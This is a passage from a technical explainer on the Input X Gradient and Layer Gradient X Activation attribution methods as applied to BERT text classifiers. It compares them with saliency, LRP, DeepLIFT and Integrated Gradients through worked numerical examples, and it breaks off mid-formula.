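# Input X Gradient and Layer Gradient X Activation on BERT token representations

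## What the two methods measure in a BERT classifier

When a text classifier labels a film review "negative", a user may want to know which words led to that label. Input X Gradient and Layer Gradient X Activation are two methods for answering such questions about a neural network. Input X Gradient multiplies each number in the network's input by the derivative of the output with respect to that number. Layer Gradient X Activation does the same with the activations of a chosen hidden layer, which are the numbers that layer produces.

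Captum, a library for PyTorch models, includes both methods under these names. In *Captum*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2020) group the library's methods by what they attribute the model's output to. Primary attribution methods, including Input X Gradient, attribute the output to the model's inputs. Layer attribution methods attribute it to the neurons of a hidden layer, and Captum's *Algorithm Descriptions* presents Layer Gradient X Activation as the hidden-layer counterpart of Input X Gradient. Both methods produce attribution scores, which are numbers for how much each part of the input or hidden layer contributed to a chosen output.

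What counts as "the input" is less obvious for text than for images, because a sentence doesn't arrive as numbers that can go up or down a little, as pixel values can. Following a sentence through a classifier helps show which numbers there are to multiply.

### From a sentence to a logit

The classifier is a BERT model. Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) trained BERT on unlabelled text, mainly to predict masked words, and then fine-tuned all its parameters on labelled examples of a particular task. BERT-base, the smaller of their two main models, has 12 layers and 110 million parameters, and represents each token as a vector of 768 numbers.

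A tokenizer converts the sentence "The film did not empower us." to lower case and splits it into tokens from a fixed vocabulary of words and word pieces. Common words stay whole, but "empower" becomes two tokens, em and ##power, where the hash signs mark a piece that continues a word. Captum's *Interpreting BERT Models (Part 1)*, a tutorial on question answering, shows the same split. The tokenizer also adds a special token, [CLS], at the start and a separator token at the end, which gives ten tokens: [CLS], the, film, did, not, em, ##power, us, the full stop and the separator. Each has an id, a whole number that gives its position in the vocabulary. Devlin and colleagues give the vocabulary size as 30,000, and the default in Hugging Face's *BERT*, the documentation of a widely available implementation, is 30,522.

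Write $n$ for the number of tokens and $t_i$ for the id at position $i$, with [CLS] at position 1. BERT looks up row $t_i$ in a table of 30,522 rows and 768 columns, and this row is the word embedding $w_i$. A second table supplies a vector $p_i$ for the position, up to a maximum of 512 positions. A third supplies a vector $s_i$ for the segment, which marks whether a token belongs to the first or the second of two texts (with a single sentence, every token gets the same one). The embedding sum is

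$$e_i = w_i + p_i + s_i .$$

LayerNorm comes next. For a vector $x$ whose 768 entries have mean $m$ and variance $v$, it computes

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - m}{\sqrt{v + \varepsilon}} + \beta ,$$

where $\gamma$ and $\beta$ are a learned scale and shift, $\odot$ is multiplication entry by entry, and $\varepsilon = 10^{-12}$ guards against division by zero. Because $m$ and $v$ depend on the vector itself, this step also affects the gradient. Call its output $h^0_i$. A reader who works from Phuong and Hutter (2022), in *Formal Algorithms for Transformers*, will not find this first LayerNorm there, since their otherwise precise pseudocode for BERT leaves it out together with the segment embeddings. The source code that Hugging Face distributes has both. The omission matters for attribution, because $e_i$ and $h^0_i$ are different vectors and a method can start from either.

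The ten vectors then pass through twelve layers of the same design, each with its own weights. Every layer begins with attention, which mixes information between positions. BERT-base has 12 attention heads per layer, and in each head three learned linear maps turn the vector at every position into a query $q$, a key $k$ and a value $v$ of 64 numbers each. The head compares the query at position $i$ with the key at every position $j$ and turns the results into weights that are positive and add up to one:

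$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{64})}{\sum_u \exp(q_i \cdot k_u / \sqrt{64})} .$$

An attention head's output at position $i$ is the weighted average $\sum_j \alpha_{ij} v_j$. The layer concatenates the outputs of the 12 heads into a vector of 768 numbers and applies another linear map. Attention in BERT runs in both directions, so the vector at "film" includes information from "not" after it as well as "the" before it.

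After attention comes a feed-forward block, which treats each position separately. It expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, applies a smooth nonlinear function called GELU, and maps the result back to 768. Around each of the two blocks there is a residual connection, meaning that the layer adds the vector that entered the block to the vector that came out, and LayerNorm follows the addition. Writing $\mathrm{Attn}$ and $\mathrm{FFN}$ for the two blocks, layer $l$ computes

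$$a^l_i = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(h^{l-1}_i + \mathrm{Attn}_i(h^{l-1})\big), \qquad h^l_i = \mathrm{LayerNorm}\big(a^l_i + \mathrm{FFN}(a^l_i)\big) .$$

The vector $h^l_i$ is the hidden state at position $i$ after layer $l$.

Of the ten final hidden states, only the one at [CLS] goes on to the classifier. Devlin and colleagues describe the last step as a single multiplication of $h^{12}_1$ by a matrix with one row per class. Hugging Face's code has an extra stage for this vector, the pooler, which applies a linear map and then the function tanh, and whose weights come from a pre-training task in which the model had to predict whether one sentence followed another. With the pooler in place, the computation ends in

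$$c = \tanh(W_p h^{12}_1 + b_p), \qquad z = W_c\, c + b_c .$$

The entries of $z$ are the logits, the classifier's raw scores for the classes, which can be positive or negative. Softmax turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing each result by their sum. For example, logits of 2 for "negative" and −1 for "positive" give "negative" a probability of about 95 per cent. These probabilities depend only on the difference between the logits, so adding 1 to both doesn't change them.

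| Stage | Symbol | Shape | In the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token ids | $t$ | $n$ | 10 |
| Word embeddings | $w$ | $n \times 768$ | 10 × 768 |
| Embedding sum | $e$ | $n \times 768$ | 10 × 768 |
| After the first LayerNorm | $h^0$ | $n \times 768$ | 10 × 768 |
| Attention weights in one layer | $\alpha$ | $12 \times n \times n$ | 12 × 10 × 10 |
| Inside a feed-forward block | – | $n \times 3072$ | 10 × 3,072 |
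| Hidden states after layer $l$ | $h^l$ | $n \times 768$ | 10 × 768 |
| Final [CLS] hidden state | $h^{12}_1$ | 768 | 768 |
| Pooler output | $c$ | 768 | 768 |
| Logits for $K$ classes | $z$ | $K$ | 2 |

In code, the matrices usually have an extra first dimension for the number of texts in a batch. Some papers, including Phuong and Hutter's, transpose the matrices, so that they have 768 rows and a column for each token.

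An attribution method explains a single number, often a logit. *Grad-SAM* (Barkan, Hauon and colleagues, 2021), for instance, explains the only logit of a binary classifier with one output, and the logit of the correct class when there are several outputs. Someone who wants to know why the model predicted "negative" would naturally explain the logit of "negative", whether or not that label is correct. Let $z_k$ be the chosen logit.

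### Gradients and backpropagation

A derivative is the rate at which one number changes as another changes. Suppose $v = x^2$ and $z = 3v$, and $x$ is 2. Then $z$ is 12, and the derivative of $z$ with respect to $x$ is coincidentally also 12, so moving $x$ from 2 to 2.01 raises $z$ by about 0.12. This rate is accurate only for small changes in $x$. Moving $x$ from 2 to 3 raises $z$ by 15, not the 12 that the rate would predict.

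The logit $z_k$ depends on many numbers, including the 7,680 in the embedding sum of the example sentence. The derivative for each number is the rate at which $z_k$ changes when only that number changes. Together these derivatives form the gradient. The gradient has the same shape as the tensor it is taken with respect to, here 10 × 768, so the two can be multiplied entry by entry. Captum's documentation describes the derivatives as the coefficients of a linear model that approximates the network around the given input.

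Backpropagation computes the derivatives for all 7,680 numbers in one forward pass and one backward pass, whereas estimating them by changing each number slightly would require running the network again for every number. It uses the chain rule, by which the derivative of a chain of steps is the product of the steps' derivatives. In the toy example, $z$ changes three times as fast as $v$, and $v$ changes four times as fast as $x$ when $x$ is 2, which gives 12 again. For BERT, the software keeps the intermediate results of the forward pass, starts at the logit, and works back through the classifier weights, the pooler, and layers 12 to 1 to the embeddings. Where a vector feeds into several later steps, as each hidden state does in attention, the software adds up the gradients from those steps.

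Addition passes the gradient on unchanged, so $z_k$ has the same gradient with respect to $w_i$, $p_i$, $s_i$ and their sum $e_i$. The backward pass computes the gradient at every hidden state before it reaches the embeddings, so attribution to a hidden layer needs no separate backward pass.

Training and attribution both use backpropagation. Training computes the derivatives of an error measure with respect to the weights, then uses them to change the weights. Attribution keeps the weights fixed and computes the derivatives of a logit with respect to the vectors that pass through the network.

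### Why attribution in text starts from vectors

The backward pass cannot go past the embeddings to the token ids. A derivative requires a quantity that can change by an arbitrarily small amount, and an id is a row number, which can only change in whole steps. Comparing adjacent rows doesn't help, because they may hold unrelated tokens. The lookup therefore has no derivative with respect to the id, but everything after it is a smooth function of the row it returns.

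There is a way of writing the lookup that seems to get around this. *Named Tensor Notation* (2021) treats a Transformer's input as *Named Tensor Notation*

 treats any other array, by giving each axis a name. One axis runs over the sequence and the other over the vocabulary, and each token is a row with a 1 at its own id and 0 everywhere else. Multiplying such a one-hot row by the embedding table picks out the word embedding. Now the input consists of numbers that one can differentiate with respect to, and the derivative of $z_k$ for vocabulary entry $u$ at position $i$ comes out as the dot product of row $u$ of the table with the gradient at $w_i$. It is the effect of blending a little of word $u$ into position $i$. But such a blend is a vector that belongs to no token, and the calculation runs through the word embedding anyway.

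For text, the "input" in Input X Gradient is an embedding. Hugging Face's BERT implementation accepts a tensor of embeddings in place of the token ids. This tensor replaces only the word embeddings, and the model still adds the position and segment embeddings to it. Input X Gradient produces 768 numbers for each token, which must then be reduced to a single score. The word "empower" is split into two tokens, em and ##power, so it gets two scores.

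### Reference, conservation and faithfulness

Measuring how much a word contributed means comparing the sentence with a situation in which the word is absent. The input or activation that represents the word's absence is called the reference, or baseline. Kokhlikyan and colleagues mention black and white images as common references for pictures. For BERT, Captum's tutorial builds a reference by keeping [CLS] and the separators and replacing every other token with a padding token. Input X Gradient and Layer Gradient X Activation don't require the user to choose a reference. They multiply the gradient by the input or activation itself, which equals its difference from zero, so both use zero as the reference.

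Once there is a reference, one can ask whether the scores add up. Let $F(x)$ be the output for input $x$, let $x'$ be the reference, and let $\phi_j$ be the score of the $j$-th number in the input. Conservation, which Kokhlikyan and colleagues call completeness, is the property that

$$\sum_j \phi_j = F(x) - F(x') .$$

If the logit is 2 for the sentence and 0.5 for the reference, conservation requires the scores to sum to 1.5. If the output at the reference is zero, the scores sum to the output itself. A method can satisfy conservation and still assign credit to the wrong tokens, for example by always giving the full difference to the first token.

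Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. They separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. Attribution scores are faithful to the degree that they reflect what the model used. Suppose the scores for the example sentence are high for "not" and for the two pieces of "empower". Most readers would find these scores convincing, since they would look at those words themselves. But if reviewers in the training data tended to write "film" when they disliked a work and "movie" when they liked it, and the classifier relies on this difference, then the scores are unfaithful. Faithful scores would be high for "film", which most readers would take for a mistake.

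Asking people whether an explanation looks right cannot settle whether it is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that people who understood the model well enough to judge wouldn't need the explanation. An explanation can also help its users without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model's answer is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the answers with sensible-looking highlights and would make better decisions, even though the highlighted tokens had no bearing on what the model computed. Mistaking a plausible explanation for a faithful one can do harm, as in their example of a judge who wrongly believes that an explanation gives the model's actual grounds for a prediction about reoffending.

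Jacovi and Goldberg also argue for judging faithfulness by degree, for a given model and task or a given region of inputs, rather than as all or nothing. An explanation approximates what the model does, so it loses information, and a thorough search will find inputs on which it is wrong. A method might be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering.

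## From saliency to gradient times input

The simplest way to turn a gradient into scores is to use the derivatives themselves. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for image classifiers and called the result a saliency map. They start from a linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A deep network isn't linear, but close to a given image $x_0$ a linear function approximates it:

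$$f(x) \approx f(x_0) + \sum_j g_j\,(x_j - x_{0,j}), \qquad g_j = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x_0) .$$

This is the first-order Taylor expansion, with the derivatives $g_j$ in place of the weights. The saliency of a pixel is $|g_j|$. A colour pixel has three values, and Simonyan and colleagues took the largest of the three magnitudes. The maps carried information about where objects were. Bounding boxes derived from the maps had a top-5 error of 46.4 per cent in the 2013 ImageNet localisation challenge. The winning entry had 29.9 per cent, but Simonyan and colleagues had trained their network only on image labels, without object positions.

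Li, Chen and colleagues (2015) applied the same idea to text in *Visualizing and Understanding Neural Models in NLP*. They computed $|g_j|$ for each of the 60 dimensions of every word embedding in a sentence, using three recurrent networks trained to classify sentiment. For "I hate the movie", saliency was high at "hate" in all three networks. For the longer sentence "I hate the movie though the plot is interesting", the simplest network had high saliency only in the second clause, yet it correctly classified the sentence as very negative. Given "though the plot is interesting" alone, the same network classified it as positive with high confidence. Its negative classification of the full sentence must therefore have relied on "I hate the movie", where saliency was low.

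Saliency measures how sensitive the score is to small changes in the input. Simonyan and colleagues describe high-saliency pixels as those that need to change least to affect the score most. This is useful for finding small edits that alter the output, but a word can contribute a lot to a logit even when small changes to the word's embedding barely affect that logit.

### Multiplying by the input

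The Input X Gradient score of feature $j$ is

$$\phi_j = x_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(x) .$$

Take the linear function $f = 0.5a + 4b$ at $a = 6$ and $b = 0.1$, where its value is 3.4.

| Feature | Value | Saliency | Input X Gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| $b$ | 0.1 | 4 | 0.4 |

Saliency ranks $b$ first because a small increase in $b$ raises $f$ eight times as much as the same increase in $a$. The product ranks $a$ first because $a$ contributes 3.0 of the 3.4. Both rankings are correct, but they answer different questions. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate this with an investor who has put \$100,000 into a fund that will multiply it by 1.05 and \$1,000 into one that will multiply it by 10. She can use the derivatives, 1.05 and 10, to decide where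 to put her next dollar, and the products, \$105,000 and \$10,000, to see where her final \$115,000 will come from. Ancona and colleagues call derivative scores local and product scores global, and argue that an explanation usually calls for global scores.

The product also has a sign, which saliency discards. The sign is positive if the feature raises the output relative to zero and negative if it lowers it. The derivative's sign alone doesn't show this. For example, if one dimension of an embedding is −3 and the derivative there is +2, the score is −6, which means that moving the value up to zero would raise the logit.

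Ancona and colleagues trace the method to work by Avanti Shrikumar's group in 2016, which first proposed it to make attribution maps sharper. Denil, Demiraj and de Freitas had used a closely related method for text in *Extraction of Salient Sentences from Labelled Documents* (2014). They took the derivative with respect to a word itself, using the one-hot form of the embedding lookup. For the word that is present, this derivative is the dot product of embedding and gradient, which is the sum of the Input X Gradient scores over the embedding's dimensions. However, they differentiated a loss instead of a logit, with the network's prediction inverted to serve as the true label, and they discarded the sign by taking the absolute value of the dot product.

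They used it to shorten film reviews, scoring each sentence by the same dot product with the vector that the lower part of their network computes for that sentence. To test the selection, they trained a separate naive Bayes classifier on full reviews. It correctly classified 83.04 per cent of test reviews when given the full text, 82.84 per cent when given only the top-ranked fifth of each review's sentences, and 73.20 per cent when given a random fifth. The scores clearly identified sentences that help predict the label. It is less clear whether they reflected what the original network used, because the test relied on a different classifier.

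### What the product estimates

The Taylor expansion explains why the product is a sensible quantity outside linear models. Suppose that feature $j$ drops to zero while everything else stays the same. Its value changes by $-x_j$, so the linear approximation predicts that the output changes by $-g_j x_j$. Writing $x_{[j=0]}$ for the altered input,

$$f(x) - f(x_{[j=0]}) \approx x_j\, g_j .$$

Input X Gradient therefore estimates how much the output would fall if the feature were zero. The estimate for setting all 768 entries of a token's embedding to zero at once is the sum of the 768 products. Measuring the real effects would take a separate forward pass for each feature or token.

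The accuracy of the estimate depends on how the derivative changes between zero and $x_j$. Ancona and colleagues show that the true effect of setting $x_j$ to zero equals $x_j$ times the average derivative over that interval. Input X Gradient uses the derivative at $x_j$ instead of the average. For a linear function the two are the same. For the earlier function $z = 3x^2$ at $x = 2$, the derivative is 12 but the average is 6, so the score is 24, while setting $x$ to zero lowers $z$ by 12. A Taylor expansion is reliable for small steps, but the step from a whole embedding to zero may not be small.

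Scores can also add up to the wrong total when features interact. Let $f = ab$ with $a = 2$ and $b = 3$. Each feature gets a score of 6, which is exactly how much $f$ falls when that feature is set to zero. But the scores add up to 12, twice the output. No method that gives each feature a single score can avoid this problem entirely, because those scores can't record the effects of features in combination. Ancona and colleagues prove that Input X Gradient and the related methods they study can match the effect of removing every possible subset of features only if the model behaves linearly.

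### When the scores add up to the output

There is a class of networks in which Input X Gradient does satisfy conservation. A function is homogeneous of degree one if multiplying its input by a positive number $t$ multiplies its output by $t$ as well, so that $f(tx) = t f(x)$. Differentiating both sides with respect to $t$ gives

$$\sum_j x_j\, \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}(tx) = f(x),$$

and at $t = 1$ the left side is the sum of the Input X Gradient scores. This is Euler's theorem for homogeneous functions. If the output grows with $t^k$ instead, the scores sum to $k f(x)$. That explains the factor of two in both $ab$ and $3x^2$, which are homogeneous of degree two.

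Many image classifiers use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, as their nonlinear function. ReLU returns $\max(0, z)$. Since $\max(0, tz) = t \max(0, z)$ for positive $t$, a network that consists only of ReLUs and linear maps without biases is homogeneous of degree one, and its scores sum to its output wherever the gradient exists. Consider $f = \max(0, 2a - b) - 3\max(0, b - a)$ at $a = 3$ and $b = 1$. The first ReLU returns 5 and the second returns 0, so $f$ equals $2a - b$ near this point. The scores are 6 and −1, which sum to the output, 5.

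Biases, the constants that a linear map adds, break this. In *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences*, Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje (2017) give the example of a single ReLU with a bias of −10, which computes $\max(0, x - 10)$. At $x = 10.1$ the output is 0.1, but the score of $x$ is 10.1. The scores sum to the output only if the bias gets its own score, here −10. In general, one can treat each bias as the weight on an extra input that always equals 1, and then the scores of inputs and biases together sum to the output. The input scores alone may be far larger than the output. BERT's linear maps have biases, and its GELU, LayerNorm and softmax aren't homogeneous of degree one, so Euler's theorem doesn't guarantee that its input scores sum to the output. A later section covers how LayerNorm and attention affect the sum.

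The same conditions connect Input X Gradient to layer-wise relevance propagation, or LRP, a method that Bach and colleagues introduced in 2015. LRP starts at the output neuron, whose relevance $R$ is its own value, and passes relevance down one layer at a time. Each neuron $i$ divides its relevance among the neurons $j$ below it in proportion to what they supplied to it:

$$R_j = \sum_i \frac{w_{ij}\, x_j}{\sum_k w_{ik}\, x_k + b_i}\, R_i ,$$

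where $w_{ij}$ is the weight from $j$ to $i$ and $b_i$ is the bias. In practice, a small number $\epsilon$ added to the size of the denominator prevents division by numbers close to zero. Variants of LRP use other rules for the division, but this is the basic one.

Kindermans, Müller and colleagues (2016) prove in *Investigating the influence of noise and distractors on the interpretation of neural networks* that with ReLU and max-pooling (which keeps the largest of several values), the basic rule gives the same scores as Input X Gradient. The proof works down through the layers, assuming that $R_i = x_i\, \partial f / \partial x_i$ holds in the upper layer and showing that the same relation holds in the layer below. For an active ReLU, the denominator in the formula equals the neuron's activation $x_i$, so it cancels the $x_i$ in $R_i$. This leaves $x_j$ times the sum of $w_{ij}\, \partial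 f/\partial x_i$ over the active neurons, and by the chain rule that sum is $\partial f / \partial x_j$. Inactive neurons have no relevance to pass on and a derivative of zero. The proof requires that biases be treated as inputs fixed at 1, which keep their share of the relevance, and that $\epsilon$ be small enough to ignore.

The two methods differ for other nonlinear functions. Ancona and colleagues show that LRP amounts to Input X Gradient with a modified backward pass, in which the ratio $\sigma(z)/z$ replaces the derivative of each nonlinear function $\sigma$. For ReLU, the ratio and the derivative are equal. For GELU, the function in BERT's feed-forward blocks, the ratio at $z = 1$ is about 0.84 and the derivative about 1.08. The two methods are therefore not equivalent on BERT, even apart from attention.

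### Saturation

A feature can determine the output and still get a score of zero. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, use the function

$$M(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1 - x),$$

which rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1 and stays at 1 from there on. At $x = 2$ the function is flat. The derivative is zero, so both saliency and Input X Gradient give $x$ a score of 0, although setting $x$ to zero would lower the output from 1 to 0. This is saturation.

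Shrikumar and colleagues describe a two-input network, $1 - \max(0, 1 - i_1 - i_2)$, with the same defect. When both inputs are 1, both get a score of zero. Even removing one input at a time fails to show that they matter, because either one alone keeps the output at 1. Something similar could happen in a review that calls a film both "dreadful" and "unwatchable", if either word alone pushes a hidden unit into its flat range. This may also have happened with "hate" in Li and colleagues' sentence, though they didn't test for it.

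Sundararajan and colleagues found signs of saturation in a language model that predicts the next word of a news text. In one passage the word "ual" appears twice, and the earlier occurrence is the only strong clue to the later one. The model gave the second "ual" a probability of 0.0062. The first "ual" had a gradient score of about 0.00005, which is too small to account for the prediction and lower than the score for "after". Explaining the logit instead of the probability helps, because softmax flattens out as a probability approaches 0 or 1, but it doesn't address flat regions further inside the network.

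ReLUs also make the scores jump abruptly. In the example with the bias of −10, the score of $x$ is 0 when $x$ is just below 10 and slightly more than 10 when $x$ is just above it, though the output hardly changes. Shrikumar and colleagues saw this in a network trained on simulated DNA sequences to recognise short patterns called motifs. Gradient times input scores rose suddenly once a stretch of DNA matched the motif moderately well, then barely differed between moderate and strong matches. Weak matches could also score too high. On handwritten digits, however, gradient times input found the pixels whose removal turns one digit into another about as well as a method designed to avoid saturation did. Saturation seems to be common in some networks and rare in others.

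### Integrated Gradients and DeepLIFT

The method it matched on the digits was Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan and colleagues propose as a cure for saturation. It replaces the derivative at the input with the average derivative along a straight line from a reference $x'$ to the input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_j = (x_j - x'_j) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j}\big(x' + \alpha (x - x')\big)\, d\alpha .$$

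For $M$ with reference 0, the derivative is 1 on the first half of the line from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half. The average is 0.5, and multiplying it by 2 gives a score of 1, the true change. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the scores sum to $f(x) - f(x')$, so Integrated Gradients satisfies conservation for any network with a gradient almost everywhere. In the passage with "ual", Integrated Gradients gave the earlier occurrence 0.0042 of the 0.0062, the highest score of any word.

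Software approximates the integral in Integrated Gradients by computing the gradient at many points on the line. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 50 points were more than enough to come within 5 per cent, but that takes 50 forward and backward passes, while Input X Gradient needs one of each. Text also raises a conceptual problem, because the points along the line are shrunken or blended embeddings that correspond to no words. The scores therefore depend in part on how the network responds to inputs unlike anything in its training data.

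DeepLIFT, from Shrikumar and colleagues, avoids the repeated passes. It runs the network once on the input and once on the reference, records every neuron's activation in both cases, and then works backwards once. At each nonlinear function $\sigma$, it replaces the derivative with the slope between the two recorded points, $(\sigma(z) - \sigma(z'))/(z - z')$. This is called the Rescale rule. In $M$, as $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the input of the ReLU falls from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0, so the slope is 0.5 and the score of $x$ is again 1. Ancona and colleagues put these methods in a common form, which makes the differences easy to see:

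| Method | Score of feature $j$ | Score of $x$ in $M$ at $x = 2$ | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saliency | $\lvert g_j \rvert$ | 0 | 1 |
| Input X Gradient | $x_j\, g_j$ | 0 | 1 |
| LRP, basic rule | $x_j$ times a gradient that uses $\sigma(z)/z$ | 0 | 1 |
| DeepLIFT, Rescale rule | $(x_j - x'_j)$ times a gradient that uses slopes | 1 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients | $(x_j - x'_j)$ times the average gradient | 1 | about 50 |

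DeepLIFT pays for its speed in other ways. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that its scores depend on how a network is built as well as on what it computes. They give two small networks that have the same output for every input:

$$\max\big(0,\ \max(0, x_1) - 1 - \max(0, x_2)\big), \qquad \max\big(0,\ \max(0, x_1 - 1) - \max(0, x_2)\big).$$

At $x_1 = 3$ and $x_2 = 1$, with zero as the reference, the Rescale rule gives scores of 1.5 and −0.5 for one network but 2 and −1 for the other. Gradients don't have this problem, so Input X Gradient and Integrated Gradients don't either. Ancona and colleagues show that DeepLIFT can also lose conservation where a network multiplies two computed quantities, and they found that it gave poor results on recurrent networks with multiplicative gates. This matters for BERT because attention multiplies queries by keys and attention weights by values.

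Integrated Gradients can also miss an input's contribution. If a network computes the smaller of two positive inputs, the derivative with respect to the larger one is zero along the whole straight path from the zero baseline to the input, so the smaller one gets all the credit. Input X Gradient gives the same result. Shrikumar and colleagues wrote another rule for DeepLIFT, RevealCancel, which tracks positive and negative contributions separately and divides the credit equally in this case. Captum implements only the Rescale rule.

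### Zeros and shifted inputs

Input X Gradient always gives a score of zero to a feature whose value is zero, whatever its derivative. Images of handwritten digits usually show white strokes on a black background with the value 0, so the whole background gets a score of zero. But the blank gap at the top of a handwritten 4 matters, because closing it would turn the digit into a 9. In the 2016 experiments by Kindermans and colleagues, saliency marked this gap as important, while gradient times input, which they computed as LRP, gave almost no importance to the area outside the strokes.

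The same experiments cast doubt on the sharpness of the product maps, which was the method's original appeal. Multiplying by the image copies the image's outlines into the map, so the map looks crisp partly because the background is zero. When Kindermans and colleagues added random noise to the digits, the background was no longer zero and the product maps got worse, while the saliency maps stayed fairly stable. Embeddings rarely contain exact zeros, and a token's score is the sum of 768 products, so a few small values won't by themselves make the score small.

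Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, construct two networks that do the same thing and get different scores. Start with a network whose first layer computes $w^\top x + b$. Add a constant vector $m$ to every input, and change the bias to $b - w^\top m$. The first layer then computes

$$w^\top (x + m) + b - w^\top m = w^\top x + b ,$$

exactly as before, so all later activations, the predictions and the gradient are unchanged. But the Input X Gradient score of feature $j$ changes from $x_j g_j$ to $(x_j + m_j) g_j$. Kindermans and colleagues tried this on a digit classifier, using pixel values from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. Both were 98.3 per cent accurate. Their saliency maps were identical, and their product maps were not. One can even choose $m$ so that the product map for a particular digit shows whatever picture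 one likes, and Kindermans and colleagues used a drawing of a cat.

One reply is that the two sets of scores are relative to different references. Zero is the black of the background when pixels run from 0 to 1, and the white of the strokes when they run from −1 to 0, so the scores should differ. The Integrated Gradients results from the same experiment support this. Its scores differed between the two networks when the reference was zero for both, but matched when the reference was a black image, because the value for black shifted along with the pixels. In general, a reference that shifts with the inputs leaves $x - x'$ unchanged. The main problem with Input X Gradient is that its reference stays at zero, whatever zero represents.

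In BERT, such a shift requires no change to a bias. Adding a vector $m$ to every row of the word table and subtracting it from every row of the segment table leaves the embedding sum $e_i$, and therefore all logits and gradients, unchanged for every sentence. The score of token $i$ also stays the same if it is computed from $e_i$, but if it is computed from the word embedding $w_i$, it changes by the dot product of $m$ with the gradient at that position.

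### Does a zero embedding mean an absent word?

So a zero word embedding has no fixed meaning in the model's computation. Sundararajan and colleagues nonetheless use the all-zero embedding as the reference for their text models, and the choice has some justification. If the lookup is written in one-hot form, changing a token's 1 to a 0 leaves a row that selects no word, which gives a zero vector as the embedding. Zero is also neutral between words, whereas any actual token would bring its own meaning.

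Still, zeroing a token's embedding does not remove the token from the sentence. If the word embedding of "not" in "The film did not empower us." becomes zero, the position and segment embeddings remain, LayerNorm rescales their sum, and the other tokens can still attend to position 5. If the whole embedding sum becomes zero, LayerNorm returns its learned shift $\beta$, which the next layer processes like any other vector. BERT's training texts contain neither kind of token, so its output for them may be arbitrary. Kindermans and colleagues note in their 2017 paper that a bad reference is harder to notice in language than in images, where one can inspect the result by eye.

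Shrikumar and colleagues suggest choosing the reference by asking what one wants to measure differences against. For DNA, they didn't use zeros. They used the average frequencies of the four letters, and for a fair comparison they gave gradient times input the same reference, multiplying the gradient by the difference from it. The same adjustment works for a word. With $g_i$ as the gradient at token $i$ and $r$ as the embedding of a chosen reference token, the score becomes

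$$(w_i - r) \cdot g_i ,$$

which estimates the effect of replacing the word with that token. It needs no extra backward pass, and it is unaffected by a shift of the word table, because $r$ shifts too. One candidate is [MASK], the token that takes the place of hidden words in BERT's pre-training and that the model has therefore learned to handle. Replacing "not" with [MASK] is a different change from setting its embedding to zero, and the two scores differ by $r \cdot g_i$. They can differ in sign, so that the same word counts for the label "negative" under one reference and against it under the other.

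## Gradient times activation at a hidden layer

The embeddings are only the first vectors that BERT computes for a token, and multiplying a value by its gradient makes sense for the later ones too. Imagine cutting the classifier just above layer $l$. The part above the cut receives the hidden states $h^l$ and nothing else about the words of the sentence, so it is a network in its own right, with $h^l$ as its input. Call it $F_l$, so that $z_k = F_l(h^l)$. Layer Gradient X Activation is Input X Gradient applied to this smaller network. The score of entry $d$ in the hidden state at position $i$ is

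$$\phi^l_{i,d} = h^l_{i,d}\; g^l_{i,d}, \qquad g^l_{i,d} = \frac{\partial F_l}{\partial h^l_{i,d}}(h^l) .$$

The layers below the cut affect the scores only through the values of $h^l$ they produce. The ten-token example sentence has 7,680 scores at each layer.

The cut can also go below the first layer. A cut at the word embeddings $w_i$ leaves the whole model above it, and the scores $w_{i,d}\, g_{i,d}$ are Input X Gradient on the word embeddings. A cut at the embedding sum $e_i$ gives Input X Gradient on that sum. Input X Gradient and Layer Gradient X Activation differ only in where the cut is. Captum's *Layer Attribution* reference page also documents an option that skips the multiplication and returns only the layer's gradient.

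### Setting a hidden state to zero

The Taylor argument for inputs carries over to $F_l$ unchanged, so the sum of the scores at position $i$ estimates how far the logit would fall if the whole hidden state there were zero:

$$F_l(h^l) - F_l(h^l_{[i=0]}) \approx \sum_d h^l_{i,d}\, g^l_{i,d} = h^l_i \cdot g^l_i .$$

In the actual intervention, called zero-ablation or knock-out, researchers set part of a network to zero and check whether the output gets worse. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) credit the first-order estimate of such effects to work from 2016 and 2017. Researchers have also used similar formulas to prune networks, since a unit with a small estimated effect is a good candidate for removal.

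When the rest of the network is linear, the estimate is exact whether one hidden unit is set to zero or several are. Suppose that $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 1$, and that the rest of the network computes $z = 3h_1 - 2h_2 + 1$, which is 5. The gradients are 3 and −2, so the scores are 6 and −2. Setting only $h_1$ to zero lowers $z$ by 6, to −1, and setting only $h_2$ to zero raises $z$ by 2, to 7. Setting both to zero lowers $z$ to 1, a fall of 4, which is the sum of the scores.

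Now suppose that the rest of the network computes

$$z = 4\max(0,\ h_1 - h_2),$$

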